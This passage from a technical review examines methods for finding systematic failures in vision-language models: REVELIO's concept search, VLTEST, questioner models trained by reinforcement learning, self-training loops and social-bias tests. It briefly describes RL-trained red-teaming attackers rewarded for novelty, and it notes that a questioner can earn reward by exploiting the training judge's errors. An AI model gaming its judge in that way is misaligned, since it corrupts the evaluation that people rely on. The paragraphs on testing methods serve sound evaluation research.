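REVELIO's first search method, beam search, starts with single concepts. It keeps the k best, adds compatible concepts to each, tests the resulting pairs, keeps the k best of those, and so on. Chaudhary and colleagues set k to 5 and allowed up to five concepts per set.

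If failure rate alone decided which sets to keep, all five might be variations on one weakness. The search therefore fills the places one at a time and lowers the score of any set that resembles one already chosen:

$$V(C) = f(C) - \lambda \max_{C' \in \Sigma} \frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|}.$$

Here Σ contains the sets chosen so far at this level, and λ determines how large the penalty for overlap is. The fraction is the Jaccard similarity, the number of concepts that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

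Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that the search has already chosen {cyclist, rain}. The set {cyclist, fog} has a failure rate of 0.75. The two sets have one of their three distinct concepts in common, so the value of {cyclist, fog} is 0.75 − 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.58. The set {barrier, night} has a failure rate of 0.60 and shares no concepts with {cyclist, rain}, so its value is also 0.60. The search therefore chooses {barrier, night}. If λ were below 0.45, it would choose {cyclist, fog}.

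Keeping several sets also matters. For Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking, only 0.5% of the driving sets tested were failure modes when k was 1, compared with 6.5% when k was 5 and 6% when it was 10. ("Failure mode" is the paper's term for a set that reaches the 60% threshold.)

### Jumping further with Thompson sampling

Beam search can reach a set of concepts only through smaller sets that scored well. REVELIO's second method therefore stops the beam search after 500 queries and uses the other 500 on sets that a statistical model selects.

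The model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown failure rates of all sets as jointly normally distributed. Its kernel specifies how closely the rates of two sets are related. Chaudhary and colleagues write each set as a list x of zeros and ones, with a one for every concept present, and use

$$k(x, x') = x^{\top}x',$$

which is the number of concepts that the two sets share. They add a noise term because five scenes give only a rough estimate. A high failure rate for {barrier, fog} thus raises the estimate for {barrier, rain}, but has no direct effect on {cyclist, cone}.

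The program then uses Thompson sampling to choose what to test. It randomly draws one failure function from those that are plausible given the results so far, finds the set of concepts with the highest value under that function, tests it on the VLM, and refits the model. A concept's effect varies little between draws if it has been tested many times, but widely if it has rarely been tested. In some draws, a rarely tested concept therefore looks like the worst of all, and the program tests it. This means the method doesn't need a separate rule for exploration.

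Chaudhary and colleagues justify the Gaussian process as a universal approximator that can capture non-linear effects, but this is not true with the kernel they chose. A Gaussian process with a dot-product kernel is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression, so every function it can draw has the form

$$g(C) = \sum_{c \in C} w_c,$$

with one weight for each concept. If an obstruction and a traffic cone both have high weights, the model predicts an even higher failure rate for the two together, whereas the measured rate was 5.7%. A more flexible kernel, the radial basis function, can represent such interactions, but with it only 5.5% of the driving sets tested were failure modes, compared with 10.5% for the simpler one. A likely reason is that 30 concepts form 435 pairs, and 200 noisy results are too few to learn how each pair interacts.

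### What REVELIO found

The team ran REVELIO on five VLMs, with Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of thinking. The table shows what share of the 200 driving sets in each run were failure modes.

| Target model | Random search | Beam search | Beam search, then Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 3.5% | 15.5% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
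| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 1.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 1.5% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5% | 42.0% | 52.5% |

The paper's main claim is that REVELIO finds on average 3 to 5 times as many failure modes as random search. For driving, averaging the ratios from the eight runs gives roughly this figure, but the average depends heavily on runs in which random search found almost nothing. With Gemini at low thinking, for example, random search found two failure modes and REVELIO found 32. In total, across the eight runs, random search found 218 failure modes, beam search 391 and the combined method 491, a little over twice as many as random search. The guided search is most useful for the better models. On Haiku, by contrast, more than a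 third of randomly chosen sets were already failure modes.

These counts also overstate the number of separate weaknesses. For Gemini at medium thinking, the first five failure modes listed for the combined method all contain distant debris in Town02, one of CARLA's maps. *FailureAtlas* would have stopped at the first, which consists of only those two concepts, but the combined method also lists four others that each add one more concept.

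Chaudhary and colleagues did not compare REVELIO with reinforcement learning, such as the deep Q-network of Sagar and colleagues, or with genetic search, because they thought both needed too many queries. However, *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports good results from a genetic search with fewer than 700 scenes per run. The program renders the inside of a car, keeps the scenes that a VLM describes worst, and recombines and alters them. Gemini 2.5 Flash got at least a fifth of the weighted answers wrong on 15.2% of the scenes from this search, compared with 1.5% of random scenes.

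REVELIO's driving results held up well when retested on new scenes. Each model's ten worst sets from the combined method had average failure rates of 94 to 100%, while the ten worst from random search averaged 48.5 to 88%. Several models also shared some weaknesses. Gemini's ten worst sets made the other four VLMs fail in 76 to 88% of scenes, compared with 17 to 45% for random sets.

The indoor results are much weaker. The paper says beam search works better than the combined method indoors because it flags more sets, but it flagged many of them by chance. For Claude Sonnet, beam search flagged 8.4% of the sets it tried, yet its ten worst sets failed on only about 2% of new images, compared with 74.5% for the combined method's ten worst.

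Beam search results also seem to vary a great deal between runs. In an indoor test with Gemini, the share of failure modes fell from 24.7% to zero when the team used ten images per set instead of five. The paper attributes this to more reliable estimates, but these can explain only part of the drop. The share of wrong answers among all queries also fell, from 19% to 0.7%. Better estimates alone cannot change that share, so the second search must have ended up among much easier sets.

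Some of the indoor failures may not be real failures. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 images and found 21 wrong answers. For four of them, the image did not show what it should, and for seven, the expected answer was debatable. Those seven images showed a toddler near a covered electrical socket, which is safe under the rules but which the VLM labeled a risk. That combination is still listed among the worst sets for both Gemini and Haiku.

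To find out why the driving scenes caused failures, the team added true-or-false statements about each concept to the prompt. Gemini at medium thinking recognised a nearby obstruction 97.6% of the time, but still chose the wrong action in 27% of the scenes that contained one. It recognised that it was approaching an intersection only 20.9% of the time. More pictures of each concept might therefore help with intersections, but probably not with obstructions. But the recognition rates may be too high, because a statement such as "a cyclist is directly ahead" also gives the VLM a hint about what to look for.

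### When single concepts give no warning

Beam search assumes that a combination with a high failure rate contains a smaller one that also fails often. Suppose a barrier alone causes failures in 10% of scenes, fog alone does too, and the two together cause failures in 80%. If five other concepts score higher, the search drops the barrier and may never test it in fog. Thompson sampling can test the pair directly, but the linear model doesn't particularly favor it.

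REVELIO's data cannot show how often this happens because they exclude pairs that the search never tried. Among the pairs it tried with Gemini at medium thinking, the largest increase over what independence predicts was 18 percentage points, while six pairs fell 33 to 44 points below the prediction. Most of these figures are based on two to four sets each, but they suggest that adding a concept to a failing set often wastes tests.

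*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence because it searches for inputs where changing both the image and the text causes a failure, but changing either one alone does not.

1. A network called VQGAN turns the image into a 32 × 32 grid of codes, each standing for a small visual element. The program replaces the 15 most common codes with others and converts the grid back into an image.
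2. Language models paraphrase the text and swap individual words.
3. Filters remove variants that probably change the right answer.
4. The VLM answers four versions: the original, the new image with the old text, the old image with the new text, and both changes together.

A joint failure counts only if the VLM is right on the first three versions and wrong on the last. The program uses a copy of the original image that has also been through VQGAN, so that damage from the conversion cannot explain the difference.

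Before seeing the target model's output, a second VLM, Llama 4 Maverick, judges whether the correct answer has stayed the same. This check is necessary because two changes that are harmless on their own can alter the correct answer when combined, which happened in 8.3% of the apparent joint failures. The full check rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures. Human annotators agreed with 89 to 95% of a sample of the remaining failures.

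In one example, the VLM said that some doughnuts were brown. It gave the same answer when either their shading was changed slightly or the question was reworded, but it answered "yellow" when both changes were made together. Duan and colleagues found 91 to 197 such failures per 1,000 joint tests on six combinations of tasks and older, specialised models, and 112 to 250 on Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The program first tests pairs of changes that the VLM handles correctly one at a time, so these rates don't estimate how often joint failures occur in general.

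The changes could cause a failure together either because they interact or because their effects simply add up. To separate the two cases, Duan and colleagues used the margin η, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. If the effects only add up, the margin for new image x and new text t should be

$$\tilde{\eta}(x,t) = \eta(x,t_0) + \eta(x_0,t) - \eta(x_0,t_0),$$

where x₀ and t₀ are the originals. Suppose, for illustration, that the margin is 2.0 at first, 0.8 with the new image and 0.9 with the new text. The prediction is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2.0 = −0.3, so the failure is no surprise. If the prediction is positive but the VLM still fails, the changes have interacted.

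Only 16.5% of the joint failures were interactions. In the other 83.5%, the VLM still answered correctly after each separate change, but the combined effect of the changes was enough to predict the failure. A search that uses only right and wrong answers can't anticipate these failures from the separate changes, but one that also uses the margin can. REVELIO's linear model might suit such a search. However, many commercial VLMs don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate the margin, and adding a barrier to a road may work differently from changing the shading of a doughnut.

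*VLTEST* finds failing inputs rather than systematic failures as defined here, because nobody can name the property that a replaced code represents. Two of the researchers had to sort a sample of 180 joint failures by hand. In 98 of them, the VLM had matched attributes to the wrong objects or misjudged how objects were arranged.

### Missing concepts and rendered images

Like the search of Sagar and colleagues, REVELIO is limited to concepts that people listed in advance. The driving list has six kinds of weather, all set at noon or in the morning, so REVELIO could not have discovered the barrier at night in the example above. All other road users in the simulated scenes are stationary. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that listing concepts by hand is their main limitation, but argue that it is easier to write dozens of concepts than to produce thousands of labelled examples.

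A simulated scene can also cause failures that have little to do with real roads. Town02, a map of a small town, was among the five concepts most associated with failure for all six model settings the team compared. Gemini made no errors in the few sets that combined Town02 with a red light or a police officer. According to the team, the look of the map makes VLMs tend to continue unless there is a conspicuous reason to stop. It is unknown whether a real street would have the same effect.

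Sorokin and colleagues rebuilt 53 of their rendered scenes in a real car, with three volunteers and a doll for the baby. A commercial prototype was right on both versions or wrong on both for 89% of the features compared, such as whether the driver was wearing a seat belt. They conclude that simulation is a reliable substitute for real scenes in early testing. But a system that gets 94% of features right in each kind of image would reach 89% agreement even if its errors in the two were unrelated. The share of simulated failures that recurred in the real car would be more informative.

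Evidence from other simulators is mixed. In *RealityBench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can document physical work, the ranking of models on rendered images carried over to real photographs for three matched questions. This helps in choosing a model, but two models can keep their ranks while failing on different scenes. *VoLo* (2026), a study of robot arms, found that object detectors trained on real photographs did badly in scenes from the MuJoCo simulator but worked in one with more realistic rendering. Making rendered scenes look more real can also introduce errors. When Sorokin and colleagues tried image generators for this, the driver's arms or the camera sometimes moved, so the correct answers no longer matched the picture.

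### Which failures are likely to happen

REVELIO also does not account for how often a scene occurs. A cone on a wet road and a wheelchair user beside a debris field count equally if their failure rates are the same. An older method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The paper includes likelihood because failures are almost always possible. For example, another car can swerve into a driver's lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

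The method uses reinforcement learning to control the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the movements of other aircraft. The program receives

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,}\\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

where R_E is a fixed reward, d measures how far the run was from a failure, and p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program first learns to cause a collision and then to do so through the most probable sequence of events. The penalty d helps because it distinguishes a near miss from a run in which nothing happened. REVELIO's beam search has no equivalent for single scenes.

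A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for likely events in which only one of them fails. This can show where a new version of a system has become worse than the old one.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and showed that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the tree search used for aircraft, and found them more efficiently. To weight REVELIO's results by likelihood in this way, a tester would need to know how often each combination of concepts occurs on real roads, including combinations too rare to appear in most datasets.

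## Training a questioner model to expose failures

REVELIO and the searches by Sagar and colleagues depend on a list of concepts, which a VLM that writes its own questions does not need. Jain and colleagues gave one VLM ordinary photographs and used reinforcement learning to train it to ask questions that a second VLM answers wrongly. The method does not change the photographs, so it searches for hard questions rather than hard scenes. It could expose a failure involving a barrier in fog only if the collection already included a photograph of one.

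### One model learns and two do not

The method uses three VLMs: a questioner, a target and a judge.

1. The questioner looks at a photograph and writes several questions in one response, so that it can make each question differ from the ones before it.
2. The target answers them. Its weights never change.
3. The judge decides whether each question is valid and whether the answer is right. A valid question is grammatical, stands alone, depends on the image and has one clear answer.
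4. A program turns the two verdicts into a reward, and training adjusts the questioner.

The reward for a question q is

$$R(q) = \lambda_1\,\Delta(q)\,V(q)\,W(q) - \lambda_2\,\bigl(1 - V(q)\bigr),$$

where V(q) is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, W(q) is 1 if the target's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Δ(q) measures how much the question differs from earlier ones. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. A valid question that the target answers correctly earns nothing, and an invalid question costs λ₂.

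Δ(q) is the sum of two terms. The semantic term compares the question with H, the earlier questions about the same photograph that the target got wrong:

$$\delta_{\text{sem}}(q) = 1 - \max_{q' \in H}\cos\bigl(e(q), e(q')\bigr),$$

where e(q) is an embedding from a small sentence model. The lexical term looks only at how the question begins:

$$\delta_{\text{lex}}(q) = \frac{1}{1 + n(q)},$$

where n(q) is the number of questions in memory, across all photographs, that start with the same words. In the main experiment it compares the first two. Suppose that the most similar earlier question has a cosine similarity of 0.7 and that four questions in memory also begin with "How many". The two terms are then 0.3 and 0.2, so the question earns 0.5λ₁ if it is valid and the target fails. An exact repeat would have a semantic term of zero, and its lexical term would keep shrinking with every further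 "How many".

The idea of rewarding novelty comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful or otherwise unwanted output. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) puts the cost of annotating one collection of about 39,000 attempts at $60,000 or more. Researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train language models as attackers, but these attackers covered few of the possible cases because their training gave them little incentive to explore. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) gave attackers extra reward for novelty, a method borrowed from curiosity-driven exploration. Their attackers covered a wider range of prompts and were at least as effective as earlier ones.

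### How the questioner learns from its rewards

Jain and colleagues train the questioner with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. For each photograph x, the questioner writes G responses y₁ to y_G with rewards R₁ to R_G. The advantage of response g is

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{R_g - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

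which is positive for responses that did better than the group's average. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_g|}\sum_{t}\Bigl(\min\bigl(\rho_{g,t}\hat{A}_g,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{g,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_g\bigr) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Bigr)\right],$$

$$\rho_{g,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{g,t}\mid x, y_{g,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{g,t}\mid x, y_{g,<t})}.$$

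The ratio ρ compares the probability of a token under the new policy with its probability before the update. If a response has a positive advantage, raising ρ for its tokens increases the objective, but only up to 1 + ε, so a single update cannot change the questioner too much. The KL term penalises distance from a reference model, which helps to keep the questions readable. (The paper prints the ratio upside down, presumably by mistake, since that version would make the best questions less likely.)

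GRPO trains only on differences in reward within a group. If all G responses for a photograph earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the questioner learns nothing from that photograph.

### What the trained questioner found

The experiments used 1,000 photographs from the COCO training set. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was both questioner and target, and Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking was the judge during training. A different model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the results, which was a sensible precaution because a questioner can also earn rewards by finding questions on which the training judge makes mistakes.

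Four of the methods in the table use no reinforcement learning. ConMe is an earlier prompting method in which the questioner sees the target's first answers before asking again. In expert iteration, the questioner trains for five rounds on its own questions that made the target fail. Lexical diversity measures how evenly the questions are spread over two-word openings.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Failure rate on valid questions | Lexical diversity | Skills |
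|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 0.30 | 87 |
| Fine-tuned on existing benchmarks | 83.9% | 37.0% | 0.23 | 89 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 0.19 | 94 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 0.30 | 93 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 131 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | 86.7% | 50.7% | 0.57 | 122 |

RL raised the failure rate by 7.7 percentage points over ConMe, the best of the other methods, but ConMe also wrote the most invalid questions. Valid failures made up 39.7% of all questions for RL, 33.9% for expert iteration and 30.6% for ConMe, so RL's lead over the next-best method, now expert iteration, falls to 5.8 points.

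According to the paper's conclusion, fine-tuning followed by RL exposes about 13% more failures than the next-best baseline, but the table shows a difference of 10.8 points from ConMe, or 27% in relative terms.

### A higher failure rate can be a worse result

The team also trained questioners with parts of the reward missing.

| Reward for a valid failure | Penalty for invalid questions | Valid questions | Failure rate | Lexical diversity | Skills |
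|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity terms | Yes | 89.7% | 66.7% | 0.16 | 105 |
| Semantic term only | Yes | 87.2% | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Both terms | Yes | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 131 |
| Both terms | No | 75.8% | 47.5% | 0.56 | 118 |

Without the diversity terms, the questioner wrote more valid questions and made the target fail on a higher share of them (two thirds), but it relied on a few templates, such as "How many", and kept targeting weaknesses it had already found. If a thousand such questions produce 667 failures at counting, a developer learns only that the model can't count, which the first few dozen would have shown.

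The failure rate is also a poor measure of how often the target model fails in ordinary use. The same 3B target failed on 32% of the untrained questioner's valid questions and on 67% of those from the questioner that repeated itself. A tester can still use the rate to compare questioners, provided their questions are equally varied.

The lexical score is a weak measure of variety. The reward favors rare two-word openings and the score counts two-word openings, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.53 mostly confirms that the questioner learned what it was rewarded for. When the reward compared the first one, three or four words instead, the score was 0.16, 0.45 and 0.32 respectively. The score also counts "How many dogs are there?" and "What number of dogs is there?" as different types of question, although they test the same thing.

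The number of skills is a more independent measure, and by that measure the collapse looks less severe. Even the questioner trained without diversity terms covered 105 skills, more than any method without reinforcement learning. The full reward added another 26 skills but lowered the failure rate by 19 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how meaningful the skill counts are.

### What a "skill" is

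To count skills, a VLM first lists the abilities that each valid question requires. A clustering program groups similar abilities, and a language model names the groups and then merges, splits or renames them. A skill counts only if more than 20 questions require it, whether or not the target model lacks that skill.

The skill count also depends on the sorting. For the same RL run, the paper reports 131 skills in one table and 126 in another, while expert iteration has 94 and 103, so RL leads by 37 skills in the first table and 23 in the second. Raising the number of questions per photograph from one to two to four increased the count from 71 to 131 to 153, but some of that increase may be because more questions make it easier for a skill to pass the threshold of 20.

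Of the 131 skills, 36 appeared only in the RL questions, including "threat assessment" and "path tracking". The paper calls these novel failure modes, but they are new only compared with the other questioners in the experiment. A skill could qualify even if another method had asked 20 questions about it. Each would need a retest on new questions before it counted as a systematic failure.

Each question also requires 3.3 skills on average, so a wrong answer does not show which skill was missing. The 3B target failed 57.5% of questions involving sign recognition, only ten points above its failure rate on all RL questions. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 49.9% of sign recognition questions, compared with 29.4% overall, so reading signs is more clearly a weakness of the larger model.

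Questions about numbers and actions peaked early in training, and those about cultural symbols and physical relations became common later. Jain and colleagues suggest that the questioner moves away from areas in which the target is more robust. But the target is frozen, so it can't have become better at counting. A simpler explanation is that the diversity terms gave less and less reward for further counting questions.

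### Judge errors and small targets

Human annotators agreed with the judge, Gemini, on 80% of its verdicts about validity and 75% of those about failure. A quarter of its failure verdicts were therefore wrong, or at least disputed, while the lead over ConMe is under eight points. If the judge errs equally often on every method's questions, its errors shrink the measured lead, as the correction formula for judges implies. If RL leads to questions whose answers the judge is also more likely to misjudge, its errors could account for much of the lead. The team reports that the human ratings support the ranking of the methods, so the lead is probably real, though its size is less certain.

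One published example shows how a difficult question can become a bad one. It asks for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign above it, but a photograph does not show compass directions. The judge's instructions also exclude compositional questions, yet the paper presents this one as evidence of more complex reasoning.

The targets were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. RL beat expert iteration in all six combinations of questioner and target. The strongest target was the hardest to make fail. The 3B questioner reached a failure rate of 47.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 44.6% on the 7B version and 29.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B. A 7B questioner raised the rate on Qwen3-VL-8B to 39.0%, so testing a better model seems to require a better questioner.

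Some weaknesses also nearly disappeared in the larger model. The 3B target failed on more than 55% of questions with negation and the 8B target on less than 8%, although the questions differed because each target faced a questioner trained against it. A list of failures from such models may not describe the leading commercial ones. Santelmo and colleagues found that closed frontier models could outperform open ones by about 10% on their blind-spot tasks even when the two did equally well on established benchmarks.

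In *FuzzingRL*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions developed against one model also make others fail. They trained a 7B questioner on pairs of its own questions, one that made the target model fail and one that did not. Over four rounds, the accuracy of the target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, fell from 86.6% to 65.5%. During training, GPT-4o judged each answer five times, and a person decided whenever its verdicts varied too much or its stated confidence was low. This uses human effort efficiently if the judge is more accurate when it is confident, which was apparently the case, since GPT-4o agreed with people on 88% of the confident cases and 61% of the others.

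The questions also made other models fail. GPT-4o's failure rate was probably about 16%, since one table reports an accuracy of 83.86%. Another table lists its failure rate as 34.47%, but that is also the final failure rate of Qwen2.5-VL-32B and probably belongs to that model. On the same questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash failed 21% of the time and people never failed. After the fourth round, the failure rate kept rising on the target model but levelled off or fell on the others, so further training was teaching the questioner the peculiarities of that one model.

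### When the answering model learns too

Jain and colleagues leave repairing the failures to future work. Training the target on the questions it got wrong would require reliable answers, which these questions lack. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid human involvement entirely by training the questioner and the answering model together.

In *VisPlay* (2025), He, Huang and colleagues start both from the same VLM. The answering model answers each question several times, and c is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The questioner's reward is

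$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - |2c - 1| - \lambda\,\frac{|K|}{G}\right),$$

where K is the group of similarly worded questions to which this one belongs, and G the number of questions about the photograph. Leaving the penalty aside, the reward is 1 if half the answers agree, 0.2 if nine in ten do, and 0 if they all do. The answering model then trains on questions with c between 0.25 and 0.75, with the most common answer as the label.

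After three rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 47.3, about the same as after training on human-written questions and answers (47.1). The 7B version's average rose from 40.4 to 48.6, compared with 50.7 after training on the human-written data.

Much of this improvement may have little to do with vision. The untrained 7B model scored 23.1% on MMMU, a test with four choices per question, where guessing would give 25%. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured 49.7% for the same untrained model on MMMU, more than the 38.3% that VisPlay's version reached after training. The 3B model first scored 32.8% on a yes/no test of hallucination, also below chance, and later exceeded 90%. Scores below chance suggest that the models did not give their answers in the expected form, and that training partly taught them to do so.

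A later comparison supports this reading. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied VisPlay to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, and their average scores over ten benchmarks changed by −0.23 to +0.26 points.

A second weakness is that the labels are often wrong. By another model's estimate, the accuracy of VisPlay's labels fell from 72% in the first round to 61% in the third, as the questions became harder. Heakl and colleagues had people check 500 generated questions and found that 24% of the labels from majority votes and 18% of those from a model judge were wrong. If three of five answers are "two mugs" when there is only one, the majority vote makes "two mugs" the label, and training rewards the wrong answer.

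Their own system, VQS, computes the answers instead. The VLM turns the picture into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their positions. A fixed program then writes a question from the record and computes the answer, for example by selecting the mugs and counting them. The VLM checks each fact the program used, one short claim at a time. People judged 94% of the answers correct, and average scores rose by 2.3 to 3.2 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for the best earlier system. But the same VLM fills in the record, checks it and supplies the answering model, so a mug it fails to detect may be missing at every stage.

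Two other systems avoid that problem by changing the image themselves. *EVE* (2026) takes its answers from the code that transforms an image. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) describes Vision-Zero as having models play a game about the difference between an image and an edited copy. The change determines the right answer, but the questions are limited to changes that a program can make.

Self-training loops also suffer from the narrowing that Jain and colleagues saw without their diversity terms. In *RISE*, the questions drifted towards mathematics and counting unless something counteracted this. The system sorts questions into six skills and gives skill k the bonus

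$$b(k) = \max\left(\frac{\bar{n} - n_k}{\bar{n}},\, 0\right),$$

where n_k is the number of recent questions on that skill and n̄ the average over all six. With an average of 100, a skill with 40 questions receives 0.6 and one with 300 receives nothing. This rewards variety in what the questions test instead of in their first two words, although the questioner assigns the skill and the answering model checks it. With this bonus, quality checks and more frequent switching between the two roles, the average over seven benchmarks rose by about four points for each of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner*, likewise maintain diversity to prevent collapse, and report that their questioner remained at least competitive at answering questions.

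*From Blind Spots to Gains* (2026) comes closest to using discovered failures as training data. Its system attributes failures to specific weaknesses, generates new data for them with tools such as web search and image editing, and diagnoses the updated model again. The paper reports steady gains on eleven benchmarks for two models, but an average over benchmarks does not show whether a particular weakness has been fixed.

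The self-training loops can make a model more reliable on questions it sometimes gets right, but they cannot correct systematic failures, where it is always wrong. If a VLM counts five cups every time there are four, all its answers agree, so VisPlay gives the question no reward and leaves it out of the training data. VQS has the right answer, but it also drops any question that the model gets wrong in all eight attempts, because eight equal rewards give GRPO no training signal. Correcting these failures requires showing the model correct answers that it did not produce itself.

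## Finding social bias and misaligned behaviour

As with the pictures of scientists, a single output is often not enough to detect social bias. A VLM that calls a woman in scrubs "a nurse" may well be right, but the answer is a sign of bias if the VLM would have called a man in the same clothes "a doctor". Finding such bias therefore means comparing pairs or batches of outputs, which uses up a budget quickly. It takes roughly 100 pictures to tell a 60% share of men from an even split, so 1,000 pictures are enough for only about ten prompts.

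### Changing one attribute at a time

A counterfactual pair consists of two images that differ in a single attribute, such as perceived gender, age or skin tone. The tester asks the target model the same question about both. If M(x) is 1 when the model answers "doctor" and 0 when it answers "nurse", the gap over n pairs is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[M(x_i^{\text{man}}) - M(x_i^{\text{woman}})\right].$$

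Nobody needs to know the right answer, because it should be the same for both images.

Suppose a model gives the same answer to both images in 160 of 200 pairs. In 30 pairs it calls only the man a doctor, and in 10 only the woman. The gap is (30 − 10)/200, or 10 percentage points. If the differences in the other 40 pairs were noise, they would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

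Photographs that differ only in gender hardly exist, so *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) uses generated images. The team combined 260 occupations with pairs of attributes in captions such as "a photo of an Asian female doctor". An image generator would normally draw a new scene for every caption, so they used a technique that makes Stable Diffusion share cross-attention maps between pictures, which keeps the pose and background similar. They filtered 5.4 million generated images down to 170,832, in sets of 10 to 30 that show the same occupation.

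Each caption combines two attributes because a bias may affect only one combination. If a model overlooks Black women but favours Black men and white women, separate tests for race and gender could both show no bias.

### Choosing the reference

For an image generator, the tester can use a neutral prompt, generate many pictures and count how often each group appears. The result needs a reference share to compare it with. Howard and colleagues use skew, a measure from research on LinkedIn's search results:

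$$\text{Skew}(a) = \ln\frac{p(a)}{d(a)},$$

where p(a) is the actual share of group a and d(a) the desired share. The skew is 0 when the two are equal and positive when the group appears too often.

As an invented example, suppose that a generator draws people from one group in 30 of 200 pictures of lawyers, or 15%. The tester distinguishes four groups, and this one makes up 20% of the country's population and 10% of its lawyers. The group is under-represented if d(a) is an equal share for each group (25%) or the group's share of the population, but over-represented if d(a) is its share of lawyers.

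| Reference | Desired share | Expected pictures | Skew | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25% | 50 | −0.51 | Too few |
| Population | 20% | 40 | −0.29 | No clear difference |
| Lawyers | 10% | 20 | +0.41 | Too many |

Generating more pictures would not settle which row is right. Matching occupational shares makes the pictures statistically realistic but reproduces any unfairness in who gets to be a lawyer. Equal shares avoid this, but depend on how many groups the tester distinguishes. Population shares depend on the country, which the prompt usually does not name. The repair by Sagar and colleagues lowered Stable Diffusion's share of men to about 54%. That is an improvement if the aim is equal shares, but would be worse if the aim were to match a profession in which 70% are men.

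Skew can also be measured in models that match images with text. Howard and colleagues gave six such models neutral captions and looked at the 12 images each model ranked highest. An even ranking would include one image for each combination of six races and two genders. For "doctor", OpenCLIP favoured Asian men, and three other models favoured Indian men. OpenAI's original CLIP retrieved slightly more women than men, but no Black women.

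The team took the skew of the most over-represented combination for each occupation and averaged it over occupations. On the occupations set aside for testing, the model ALIP averaged 1.40, which means that the top combination typically appeared about four times as often as it should. Two other models, CLIP and FLAVA, scored 1.02 and 0.98. However, picking 12 images at random from an evenly mixed collection would also give an average of about 1.0, because chance nearly always puts two to four images into some combination. By this measure, CLIP and FLAVA were no more skewed than a random choice. They could still favour the same group across many occupations, which this average would not show.

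Fine-tuning on the generated images lowered CLIP's score to 0.77 on occupations it had not seen in training. The score can fall below the random level because the images in a set are nearly identical apart from the group, so a model that ignored the group would tend to rank them together. Skew also fell on two collections of real photographs, from 0.269 to 0.219 and from 0.323 to 0.283. But fine-tuning also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.3% to 55.4%.

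### Letting a program propose the biases

Both tests require someone to decide beforehand which attribute to look at. *OpenBias* (2024) leaves this to a language model.

1. The language model reads a collection of captions and proposes possible biases, each with a list of classes and a question that distinguishes them.
2. The target model generates several images per caption.
3. A VLM answers the question for every image.

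If a share p_c of the images falls into class c and there are k classes, the severity of the bias is

$$1 + \frac{\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c}{\ln k}.$$

This score is 0 if all classes have equal shares and 1 if every image belongs to the same class. A split of 90% to 10% between two classes scores 0.53. Equal shares therefore count as unbiased, which is debatable for gender and odd for many other attributes. For example, a generator would count as unbiased only if it drew rare dog breeds as often as Labradors.

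In three versions of Stable Diffusion, the method found familiar gender and race biases and some that earlier work had not looked for, such as in the brand of laptop shown. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to identify which words in a prompt influence a bias.

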